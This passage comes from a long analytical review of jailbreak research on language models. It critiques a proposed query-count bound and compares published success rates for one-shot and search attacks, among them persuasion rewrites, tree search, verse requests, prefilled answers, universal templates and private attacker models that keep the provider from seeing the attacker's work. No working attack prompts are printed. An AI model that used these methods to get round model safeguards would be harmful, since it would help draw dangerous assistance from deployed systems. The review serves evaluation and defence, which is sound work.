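which does follow from Fano's inequality if the responses are independent once T is known. At ε = 0.01, it is at least as strict as the claimed minimum once K reaches about 211. A hidden system prompt has vastly more possibilities than that, so the claimed minimum holds for extracting one, although it is then far too low. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely prompts, the attacker would need about 98 bits rather than 6.64. Almost all of the requirement comes from the number of possibilities, and very little from the accuracy the attacker wants. For K = 2, the same formula gives a negative minimum.

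### Where the logarithm comes from

The log₂(1/ε) term does appear in the theory of sequential hypothesis testing, which studies how long to keep collecting evidence. For two hypotheses and one kind of observation, *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) identifies the best procedure as a test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. The tester starts from even odds and, after each response, multiplies the odds by how much more likely that response would be under "yes" than under "no". For an error of 1%, the tester stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 in either direction.

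The average number of queries is then roughly log₂(1/ε) / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average number of bits by which a response shifts the odds towards the truth. D has no upper limit, while mutual information about a yes-or-no question can't exceed one bit. The proof in Kaneko and Baldwin treats the two quantities as nearly interchangeable, and so wrongly divides log₂(1/ε) by the mutual information.

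Suppose each response independently points to the right answer 60% of the time. The mutual information is 0.029 bits per query, so the claimed minimum is 229 queries. D is about four times as large, at 0.117 bits. Wald's test stops when one answer leads by 12, which takes about 59 queries on average and gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Even a majority vote over a fixed 135 or so responses meets the 1% target. Fano's inequality rules out fewer than 32 queries.

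This matters to a provider that wants to use the formula to set a usage limit. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, recommends treating disclosure as a budget, calculated by multiplying the leak per query by the number of queries allowed. In the 60% example, a limit of 200 queries would look safe by the formula, but an attacker would usually need far fewer.

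With more than two hypotheses, there are two costs. Naghshvar and Javidi build on an earlier result about communication with feedback, in which the number of observations is roughly

log₂ M / I + log₂(1/ε) / D,

where M is the number of hypotheses and I and D are the best available rates. The first term is the cost of finding the likely answer and the second is the cost of making sure of it.

These formulas describe how soon an attacker can correctly guess T, which is not quite the same as jailbreaking, because a jailbreaker wants T to be "yes". An attacker who predicts with 99% accuracy that a prompt will fail has made no error in the theorem's sense, but has not obtained any harmful help. Kaneko and Baldwin define failure as an unsuccessful attack, yet their proof bounds the probability of a wrong guess.

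### What happened when models disclosed more

The experiment covered GPT-4o-mini (which the paper labels GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. There were three tasks: extracting a hidden system prompt, jailbreaking the model, and recovering text that the researchers had made it forget. In each, the attacker could see one of four things:

- the answer text alone
- the text and token probabilities
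- the text and the model's reasoning
- all three

Kaneko and Baldwin used PAIR and a version of GCG as adaptive attacks, their term for iterative searches. GCG here searched against the target itself, so it wasn't one-shot. Both attacks used the extra signals as feedback. The non-adaptive attack sent paraphrases of a starting request until one succeeded. All attacks stopped after 2,000 queries.

Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and the paper reports them inconsistently. The conclusion says that jailbreaks went from thousands of queries to tens, but the results section reports roughly a tenfold reduction from exposing both signals.

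The direction makes sense because two refusals can read exactly the same even when the model was close to complying in one case and nowhere near it in the other. Token probabilities can show the difference, so a search can use them to choose which prompt to improve. *What do your logits know?* (2026) supports part of this with a different kind of experiment. It found that logits, the scores from which a model calculates token probabilities, retained information about the input that had no effect on the model's yes-or-no answer. An attacker can read such information directly if a service exposes the probabilities, or recover it by repeating queries, because the model's random choices gradually reveal the probabilities behind them. Hiding the probabilities therefore increases the number of queries an attacker needs but does not remove the information.

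To test the inverse relationship, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the queries. The seven models' average slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the paraphrases. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, but one of the DeepSeek-R1 regressions did (p = 0.039). With about 20 regressions, roughly one such result would be expected by chance.

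Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the models' output less random, gave similar results. The estimated leak fell, the number of queries rose, and the slope stayed near −1.

This is good evidence that these searches needed fewer queries as the target disclosed more, and that the reduction closely tracked the estimated leak, but it isn't evidence for the claimed minimum. The reported comparisons vary the leak but not the tolerated error, so they don't test the log₂(1/ε) term. A slope of −1 would fit the minimum from Fano's inequality just as well, because that minimum is also inversely proportional to I. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than their bound, but that may be because PAIR and GCG are far from the best possible attacks.

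The size of the leak is also uncertain. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it by training a small network to relate the signals to success, using methods that in theory give lower bounds on the mutual information. They call this conservative, but it is risky for a provider, because underestimating the leak means overestimating how many queries an attacker needs.

It is also unclear what the estimates measure. For jailbreaks, a classifier decided success from the response text. If T is the success of that response, the text already determines it, and token probabilities can't add information about it. Yet the paper estimates that revealing probabilities or reasoning leaks about half a bit more per query. T may refer to a later outcome, which the definitions leave unclear, or the extra signals may have made success easier for the network to recognise.

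The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate than that of probabilities. Kaneko and Baldwin obtained reasoning from GPT-4o-mini and the OLMo 2 models by asking them to think step by step. That instruction may change what a model will answer as well as what it reveals, so some of the saving could come from changed behaviour.

### What this means for one-shot attacks

This experiment shows that uninformed attempts are inefficient, but it doesn't test prompts prepared with knowledge of the target. Its non-adaptive attack was repeated sampling, with up to 2,000 attempts. The target model itself wrote the paraphrases, under an instruction to preserve the original intent, and nobody had selected them for their chance of success on that model. The poor results therefore don't imply that one-shot attacks should fail, even though one-shot attacks don't adapt to the target's answers either.

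The flat slopes are even weaker evidence about prepared prompts. The paraphrasing attack did not use token probabilities, so exposing them raised the estimated leak without changing the number of queries. This flattens the slope regardless of how good the prompts are.

As a simplified case, suppose an attacker has 64 prompts and knows that exactly one works on the target, but not which one. Identifying it takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. If the attacker sends the prompts one by one, the first attempt yields about 0.12 bits on average, because a refusal was the likely result anyway, and finding the right prompt takes 32.5 attempts on average. Six preparatory questions that each halved the list would identify the prompt, and the attack itself would then take one call.

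On this view, reconnaissance moves the gathering of information elsewhere. The attacker may get it from earlier queries to the target, from published results, or from experiments on another model. If S is everything the attacker learned beforehand, the uncertainty that remains is

H(T) − I(S;T).

If S narrows the 64 prompts to four, two bits remain, and a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time instead of 1.6%. The attack still needs six bits in total. This is an interpretation of the theory, and Kaneko and Baldwin did not test it.

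What an attacker has already learned can also make later queries more informative. Suppose the target is one of 20 equally likely models, and for each model there is a question that reveals one useful bit about it but gets a random answer from the others. An attacker who picks one of these questions at random gains 0.05 bits on average. After identifying the model, the attacker can ask the right question and gain a full bit. The proof in *Bits Leaked per Query* doesn't account for this either, because it calculates the maximum leak from what the attacker knows at the start and applies that limit to every later query.

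Work on hypothesis testing gives some reason to think that a rough division into two stages can be efficient. In one strategy that Naghshvar and Javidi analyse, the tester first uses observations that separate all the hypotheses, then, once one hypothesis looks likely enough, switches to observations that best distinguish it from the rest. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) concludes from a two-stage strategy of this kind that coarse adaptation is enough to gain the benefit of adapting. It also finds that the tester's expected loss grows logarithmically with the penalty for error whether or not the tester adapts, although the rate can differ. These results assume that the tester knows how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, which an attacker generally has to estimate.

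Information also can't raise a prompt's success rate. If the best available prompt succeeds half the time because the target's answers are random, an attacker who knows everything about the target still fails half the time with one call. Results from another model are useful only to the extent that the two models respond alike. A direct test of reconnaissance would give two groups of attackers the same prompts and one target call per request, let only one group do reconnaissance, and count all the queries that group used.

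## How often does a single prepared prompt succeed on current models?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often one prepared prompt works when the attacker hasn't profiled the target. Success rates ranged from below 1% to above 99%, depending on the model, the kind of request and what the interface lets the attacker send.

The most detailed figures for recent models come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In its test of three Anthropic models, one persuasive prompt per request drew harmful help 3.00% of the time from Opus 4.8, 0.42% from Fable 5 and 7.63% from Fable 5.1.

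### The Italian Institute's test

The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories, from insulting speech and bad financial advice to malware and child exploitation. An open-weight model without refusal behaviour wrote the attack prompts. There were four kinds of attack:

- Persuasion, the PAP method, which rewrites each request once and uses no feedback from the target.
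- Tree search, the TAP method, with three steps, at most four surviving branches and three rewrites of each.
- Iterative refinement, the PAIR method, with up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams.
- Static obfuscation, which applies six fixed transformations, such as encodings and familiar role-play templates.

Persuasion and static obfuscation are one-shot attacks, but a single "attempt" at tree search can call the target model many times. If the search followed TAP's original design, it could send 3 prompts in the first step, 9 in the second and 12 in the third, for a total of 24.

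During each attack, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then judged every flagged response: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. Franco counted a response as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated it harmful.

The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the responses that the scorer had flagged in the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8. Without the panel, the success rate for those attacks would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%. Gemini rated 20% of all flagged responses harmful, while the other four judges each rated between 58% and 67% harmful. Most confirmed jailbreaks were therefore ones that all four of those judges had rated harmful.

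| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

*Confirmed jailbreaks as a share of attempts. Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so that row isn't directly comparable with the others.*

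Static obfuscation almost never worked. Its success rate is calculated per attempt, with six attempts per request, but the share of requests that succeeded is also small. The 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 requests, or 1.0%, and the 17 on Fable 5 from at most 0.2%. Popular public jailbreaks did far better on the open-weight models that Shukla and colleagues tested. An attacker who chose a template based on those results would probably waste their only attempt on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

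Fable 5.1 is unusual because a single persuasive prompt worked almost as often as a full tree search. Tree search had 685 confirmed successes and persuasion had 597, although Franco at one point calls persuasion the most effective attack on this model. Persuasion did better in only three of the ten categories, most clearly for criminal and economic requests, where it succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 11.3% for tree search.

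These counts may understate tree search's lead on Fable 5.1. Only the tree search campaign on that model used a different scoring model to flag responses, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of those it flagged, compared with 71.8% for persuasion. A scorer that flags so few doubtful responses may also miss some real jailbreaks, and the panel saw only flagged responses.

The newest of the three models was also the easiest to jailbreak, though only under a fairly strict definition of success. With persuasion and tree search combined, the rates for different panel rules were:

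| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. Moving from four judges to five removes about three quarters of the successes on Opus 4.8 and only half of those on Fable 5.1, although Franco writes that it reduces each model's rate by a similar factor. The strictest judge evidently found more of Opus 4.8's answers harmless or incomplete.

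### Empty responses

The models also differed in how often they returned any text. Across persuasion and tree search combined, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty response can't count as a jailbreak, so Franco recalculated the success rates without those attempts.

| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
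| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, non-empty responses only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, non-empty responses only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When only attempts that drew any text are counted, Fable 5 goes from clearly the safest model on tree search to about level with Opus 4.8. Its 393 confirmed jailbreaks are 5.0% of all 7,826 attempts but 9.7% of the roughly 4,000 that drew text. The large differences on persuasion remain, with Fable 5.1's rate still nearly 14 times Fable 5's. Franco concludes that the three models resist search about equally well once they engage with a request, and that the real difference between them is in how they respond to persuasive framing.

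That conclusion goes somewhat too far. Excluding empty responses still keeps written refusals, so the comparison isn't limited to cases where the model engaged. Two models could get different adjusted rates only because one refuses in words and the other returns nothing.

Each model's adjusted rate also covers a different set of requests. If Fable 5 mostly returned nothing to the most dangerous requests, the remaining ones would be milder and easier to get answered. A fairer comparison would use only the requests to which all three models responded. The study's text describes the persuasion result as this kind of comparison, but its table uses each model's own responses.

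The empty responses could come from the model, from a filter around it, or from a fault in the gateway through which Franco reached all three models. If the model itself refused, it would probably do the same elsewhere, but another product built on the same model may not have the filter.

An attacker with a single attempt fails if the response is empty, so 0.42% is the better estimate of the chance of success against Fable 5 as Franco accessed it. The adjusted 0.7% is more relevant to how often attacks would succeed if the model returned text more often.

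### How early searches succeed

Tree search did better than persuasion on all three models, but many of its successes came in the first step, before it had any feedback from the target. The first step accounted for 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1, about half in each case. These totals don't match the confirmed counts of 393 and 685, so only the approximate share is reliable.

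In TAP's original design, the attacker model writes its first prompts before seeing any answer from the target. About half of the successes therefore came from repeated sampling with up to three first drafts, so they aren't one-shot successes. They do suggest that much of tree search's advantage may not come from adapting to the target.

The early successes are weak evidence for Franco's conclusion that extra steps gain an attacker little, because the search had only three steps. Even if successes had been spread evenly, two thirds would have come in the first two. Easy requests also succeed in the early steps, leaving only the difficult ones for later. The PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8 had up to 12 rounds, and their successes were more spread out, though still concentrated in the first two rounds.

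*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a much smaller study, found a similar pattern in continuous conversations. It used a specially trained attacker model against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model faced the same five harmful objectives in separate conversations, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. The three target models also scored each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as a jailbreak if at least two of them gave it 4 or more.

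The attacker's opening prompt succeeded in three of 15 conversations, and all three judges gave those responses the maximum score. A fourth conversation produced a jailbreak in round two, when the attacker gave GPT-5.2 a more innocent reason for a request it had just refused. The other eleven ran for the full ten rounds without a jailbreak, so about 100 rounds after the opening prompts produced one success.

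This gives a one-call success rate of 20%, but with so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. The actual uncertainty is greater because the conversations weren't independent. Two of the three first-round successes were for the same objective, a fake academic abstract, which is among the milder harms in these studies.

The lack of later successes may partly reflect the attacker's limitations. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-prompt examples, and during development it tended to drift from its objective in long conversations. It also refused to write a prompt three times, all when Gemini was the target. The target's earlier refusals also stayed in the conversation, which may have made further refusals more likely. TAP avoids this by starting a new conversation for each prompt.

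### How far to trust the persuasion figures

The largest difference in the Italian Institute's results is between Fable 5, at 0.42%, and Fable 5.1, at 7.63%. Some of the increase could come from better-written prompts rather than from a difference between the models, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker model, Qwen3.8 27B, in place of Qwen3 32B.

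Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the difference in attacker models explains the whole gap in success rates. The two attacker models are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should also help about equally with every kind of attack, but the gap is very large for persuasion and, Franco says, zero for tree search once empty responses are excluded.

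The third reason is the weakest. The study's own table shows a gap for tree search, 9.7% versus 12.1%. Better writing could also matter much more for persuasion, because a persuasive attack depends entirely on one draft, while a tree search can recover from a bad draft by trying others. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this. Until someone does, the evidence supports a real decline in resistance to persuasion but doesn't establish that it was eighteenfold.

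Franco also reports no success rate for the plain requests. Some subcategories, such as medical and legal advice, include questions that a model might partly answer even if asked plainly. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the 7.63% came from the persuasion.

Humans have not audited the results at scale. Franco read a small random sample of persuasion successes on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with something like a refusal, but Franco says they mostly went on to supply the requested content. This gives some reassurance that the judges weren't counting harmless responses as jailbreaks, but it covers only the clearest cases for one model and one attack. The panel reviewed only flagged responses, so any unflagged jailbreaks would raise the true rates.

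Finally, Franco did not reproduce the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that an operator might add to a product, and these would probably lower the rates. The prompts also came from a general procedure, with no preliminary study of the target. An attacker who had learned which kinds of persuasion work on Fable 5.1 might do better than 7.63%, though the test can't show by how much.

### Requests in verse

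Changing a prompt's style can be enough to make it work on many models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. They didn't adapt the poems to particular models, so this was a one-shot attack without reconnaissance.

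The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. These succeeded 62% of the time on average. For a larger test, they used 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each into verse in a single pass. The average success rate rose from 8.1% for the original prompts to 43.1% for the verse.

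The larger test is the better evidence about style. The researchers give no results for prose versions of the 20 handmade poems, so the 62% doesn't separate the effect of verse from the effect of the subjects they chose. The 1,200 prompts do have a baseline, and the effect varied enormously between companies:

| Company | Original prompts | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
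| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the title is misleading because the results varied widely between models. The success rate fell from 2.3% to 0.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Mistral's Magistral Medium gave harmful help on 77.2% of the verse prompts.

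Handmade poems succeeded much more often than automatically converted prompts on some of the more resistant models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gave harmful help on 7 of the 20 handmade poems (35%) but only 5.5% of the converted prompts. Careful writing may matter more when a model is hard to jailbreak. But the two sets covered different requests, and each handmade poem accounts for five percentage points of that set's result.

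Three open-weight models judged the responses by majority vote. They were instructed to count any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even without usable details. That is looser than the four-of-five rule in the Italian Institute's study, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable. Bisconti and colleagues describe their rates as a likely lower bound but acknowledge that model judges tend to overcount harmful answers, which would inflate the rates. They did check 600 responses with human raters and report strong agreement.

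*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a paper on the same technique, describes the original study as an unreviewed preprint. It links the result to a known weakness of safety training, in which a model may learn to refuse harmful requests in ordinary instructional prose but not the same requests in an unfamiliar style.

All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have had time to respond. Static obfuscation failed almost completely on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which shows that publicly known disguises can stop working. Verse wasn't among the six transformations in that test, so how well it works on those models is unknown.

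### Model, subject and interface

In these studies, the success of a one-shot attack depends more on the choice of model than on almost anything else. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a test of 15 models, single-turn attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. With several turns, the range was 7.9% to 88.3%, and the models ranked differently. Success rates rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1, but fell for all three Amazon Nova models. A model's resistance to single-turn attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to multi-turn attacks, and vice versa.

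FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, automatically combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts and ran them on four models to find prompts that work reliably across many requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

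This fits with Franco's results, even though Franco did jailbreak Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on 5% of requests there, with a new prompt for each one, and many of those requests concerned milder harms. FAR.AI wanted one prompt that worked on most requests about the most dangerous subjects. With such a prompt, an attacker needs only one call for each new request and has a better than 75% chance of success. Against Fable 5, an attacker would have to prepare a separate prompt for each request and expect most of them to fail.

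Success rates also depend on the subject of the request, but the ranking of subjects differs between models and studies. In the persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 was weakest on cybersecurity, giving harmful help on 7.0% of requests, while Fable 5.1 did so on only 1.2% of the same requests. Fable 5.1's rates ranged from 1.0% for privacy to 15.7% for criminal and economic requests. Privacy was one of the safest categories for all three models under persuasion, but it had the highest success rate of any category in the verse study, at 52.8%. Some of this contrast may be due to the two studies using different requests.

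Averages over broad categories also obscure larger differences between subjects. With persuasion and tree search combined, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help on 45.6% of attempts concerning psychological manipulation, compared with 8.2% overall. An average can therefore be far from an attacker's success rate on one subject.

The success rate can depend as much on the interface as on the model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a Moonshot AI model on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied 0.3% of the time when asked directly, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. The 99.4% figure is a maximum, not an average.

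This attack requires control over the model's side of the conversation. Some programming interfaces allow this, but a person typing into an ordinary chat window usually can't do it. The 99.4% figure therefore describes what can happen through an interface that accepts such input, and doesn't apply to every product that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, found that an attacker could reuse one fixed text across many requests. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control the whole conversation. A company can restrict what its own interface accepts, but it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

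## Is a one-shot attack cheaper than a search?

A one-shot attack uses one target call per request, so no search can use fewer. But attackers have other costs too, and a method that saves target calls often spends more elsewhere:

- Target calls cost money, and the provider can see every one of them.
- Attacker-model calls go to a second model that writes or rewrites the prompts. The attacker usually controls that model, so the target's provider doesn't see these calls.
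- Preparation includes fingerprinting the target and trying known jailbreaks on it. The attacker pays for this once and can spread the cost over later requests.
- Human skill goes into writing prompts and choosing techniques, and experiments rarely put a price on it.
- Accounts are a cost if the provider notices failed attempts and suspends the attacker.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) advises researchers to count target calls, attacker-model calls and judge calls separately, including failed calls and retries. Two attacks that draw the same number of responses can still differ in cost, for example, if one draws longer responses.

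Searches can be expensive even for researchers. In the Italian Institute's study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco abandoned a test of PAIR on Fable 5.1 after running out of credit. The test allowed up to 96 rounds for each of 7,826 requests, so it could have taken about 750,000 calls to the target model.

### Comparing attacks at the same number of calls

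An ordinary attack success rate ignores the resources an attack uses. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success on the first query counts the same as one that used up the whole budget. Its proposed score takes up to 20% off a success, depending on the number of steps. This penalty is mild enough that a search that succeeded on 85% of requests, always at the last possible step, would score 68% and still beat a one-shot attack that succeeded on 60%.

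*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares attacks at the same number of target calls. It reports ASR@B, the success rate within B calls per request, and average target calls, the mean number of calls up to and including the first success. A failed request counts as B calls in that average.

Suppose an attacker can make up to 100 calls for each of four requests. Three succeed, on calls 1, 5 and 14, and the fourth uses all 100 calls without succeeding. ASR@100 is 75%, and the average is (1 + 5 + 14 + 100) / 4 = 30 calls, most of which come from the single failure.

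He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and GPT-4o. Refusals, blocked responses and exploratory calls all counted towards the budget. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 judged the responses.

The ranking of attacks depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. That lead is only nine of 200 requests, and Best-of-N used more calls on average (27.4, compared with 16.2).

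The averages for all five models, on a second set of 100 requests, show a similar reversal:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM has an attacker model rewrite the request and then places the result in a ready-made scenario. Only the first column matters for a one-shot attacker, and ReNeLLM already has a large lead there.

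On Llama 3.1 8B, a single fixed template from CodeAttack, a set that presents requests as programming tasks, succeeded on 62% of requests with one call each. PAIR and Best-of-N both had lower success rates even after ten calls.

Large budgets also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each harmless response, independently each time, it would accept at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that repeated judging can add successes much as repeated sampling does. Such errors would inflate ASR@100 much more than ASR@1, making one-shot attacks look worse by comparison.

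### Why fixed templates do well in one study and fail in another

The strong results for templates seem to contradict the Italian Institute's finding that static obfuscation almost never works. He and colleagues tried every template in three published sets and counted a request as a success if any template worked. On average across the five models, the eight CodeAttack templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests, the five encodings on 88.5%, and the eight fictional scenarios on only 24.1%.

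The choice of target model explains much of the difference between the two studies. He and colleagues also ran the CodeAttack templates on three newer commercial models, this time with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Target model | Llama Guard 4 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 89% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Not reported | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | 11% |
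| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not reported | 11% |

Changing the judge lowered the results for the two gpt-oss models by only three and six percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the drop to 33% or 11%. The models' ages don't fully explain the drop either, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models in the same month. Commercial services may have extra filters, or their models may have had more training against known templates.

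The set of requests seems to matter little for CodeAttack, which averaged 90.7% success on one benchmark and 91.2% on the other. It can matter a great deal for other templates, such as the fictional scenarios, which succeeded against GPT-4o on 34% of requests in one benchmark and 65% in the other. The requests in the Italian study probably don't explain its near-zero success rates, because many were milder, which should have made success more likely.

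That leaves a gap between 11% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 1% on Opus 4.8. The Italian study didn't use programming templates, and its requirement that four of five judges agree may be stricter than a single GPT-4o verdict. The two studies overlap most closely on encodings, but He and colleagues don't report results for them on the newer commercial models. Settling the question would require testing the same templates on the same recent models with the same judges.

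Some fixed prompts still work. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the CodeAttack templates had only an 11% success rate on the same model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying published prompts, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of popular attacks. They didn't measure how much difference this made, but it would help explain both results.

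### Moving the work to another model

ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it does more work before sending a prompt to the target. In the tests by He and colleagues, a filter checked whether each rewritten prompt still counted as harmful, and the attacker model rewrote again any that didn't.

The table gives the smallest target-call budget at which each attack succeeded on at least 60% of requests, and the average number of attacker-model calls per request at that budget.

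| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: target budget | Llama 3.1 8B: attacker calls | Llama 3.1 70B: target budget | Llama 3.1 70B: attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 3 | 6.7 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | 7 | 3.8 |

*The tests on the two models used different requests and different attacker models, so the columns for one model aren't directly comparable with those for the other.*

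On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request but made more than twice as many attacker calls as PAIR. On Llama 3.1 70B, it again needed only one target call per request and made about as many attacker calls as PAIR. He and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks that use an attacker model was best on both measures at every success rate they examined.

The difference in target calls is somewhat smaller than the difference in budgets, because a search stops when it succeeds. PAIR makes roughly one attacker call for each target call, so on the 8B model it probably used about seven target calls per request, not 13. Its total would then be about 14 calls, compared with 18.5 for ReNeLLM. On the 70B model, the totals would be about 7.6 for PAIR and 4.8 for ReNeLLM. These totals leave out calls to ReNeLLM's filter and to the judge.

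Attackers have good reason to prefer calls to the attacker model over calls to the target, even when this means more calls in total. The attacker models here were open and had about seven billion parameters, small enough to run privately, so the target's provider would see only the finished prompt.

### What repetition alone can achieve

Some of a search's success comes simply from trying many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all T of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so at least one succeeds with probability

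1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

With p = 0.2, ten attempts succeed 89% of the time, even though the attacker has learned nothing from the failures.

But 0.2 has to be the probability for each request, not just the average. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives every request its own probability of success, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* describes a similar model in which that probability is unknown. Three cases with the same average of 20% give very different results after ten tries:

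| How success is distributed | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every request | 20% | 89% |
| Spread smoothly, with low probabilities most common | 20% | 71% |
| 40% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 20% | 50% |

*The middle row assumes a Beta(1, 4) distribution, for which the success rate after T tries is T / (T + 4).*

In the last case, nearly all the vulnerable requests succeed within ten tries, and more tries can't help with the others. For a given average success rate of one call, ASR@10 is highest when every request is equally easy, so an estimate based only on that average will usually be too high.

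A one-shot success rate of 60% is ambiguous for the same reason. The prompt might always work on 60% of requests and never on the rest, or it might work 60% of the time on every request. A second try adds nothing in the first case and raises the rate to 84% in the second. *The Great Pretender* proposes a stricter measure, which counts a request as a success only if every repeated attempt succeeds. With ten attempts, the rate would still be 60% in the first case but 0.6% in the second.

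### Does the target's feedback help?

A search is worth its complexity only if it does better than repeating its first step. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared the two in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, while developing detectors for cyberattack requests. Their attacker model had up to ten turns per request and could see whether each earlier prompt had worked. They ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests.

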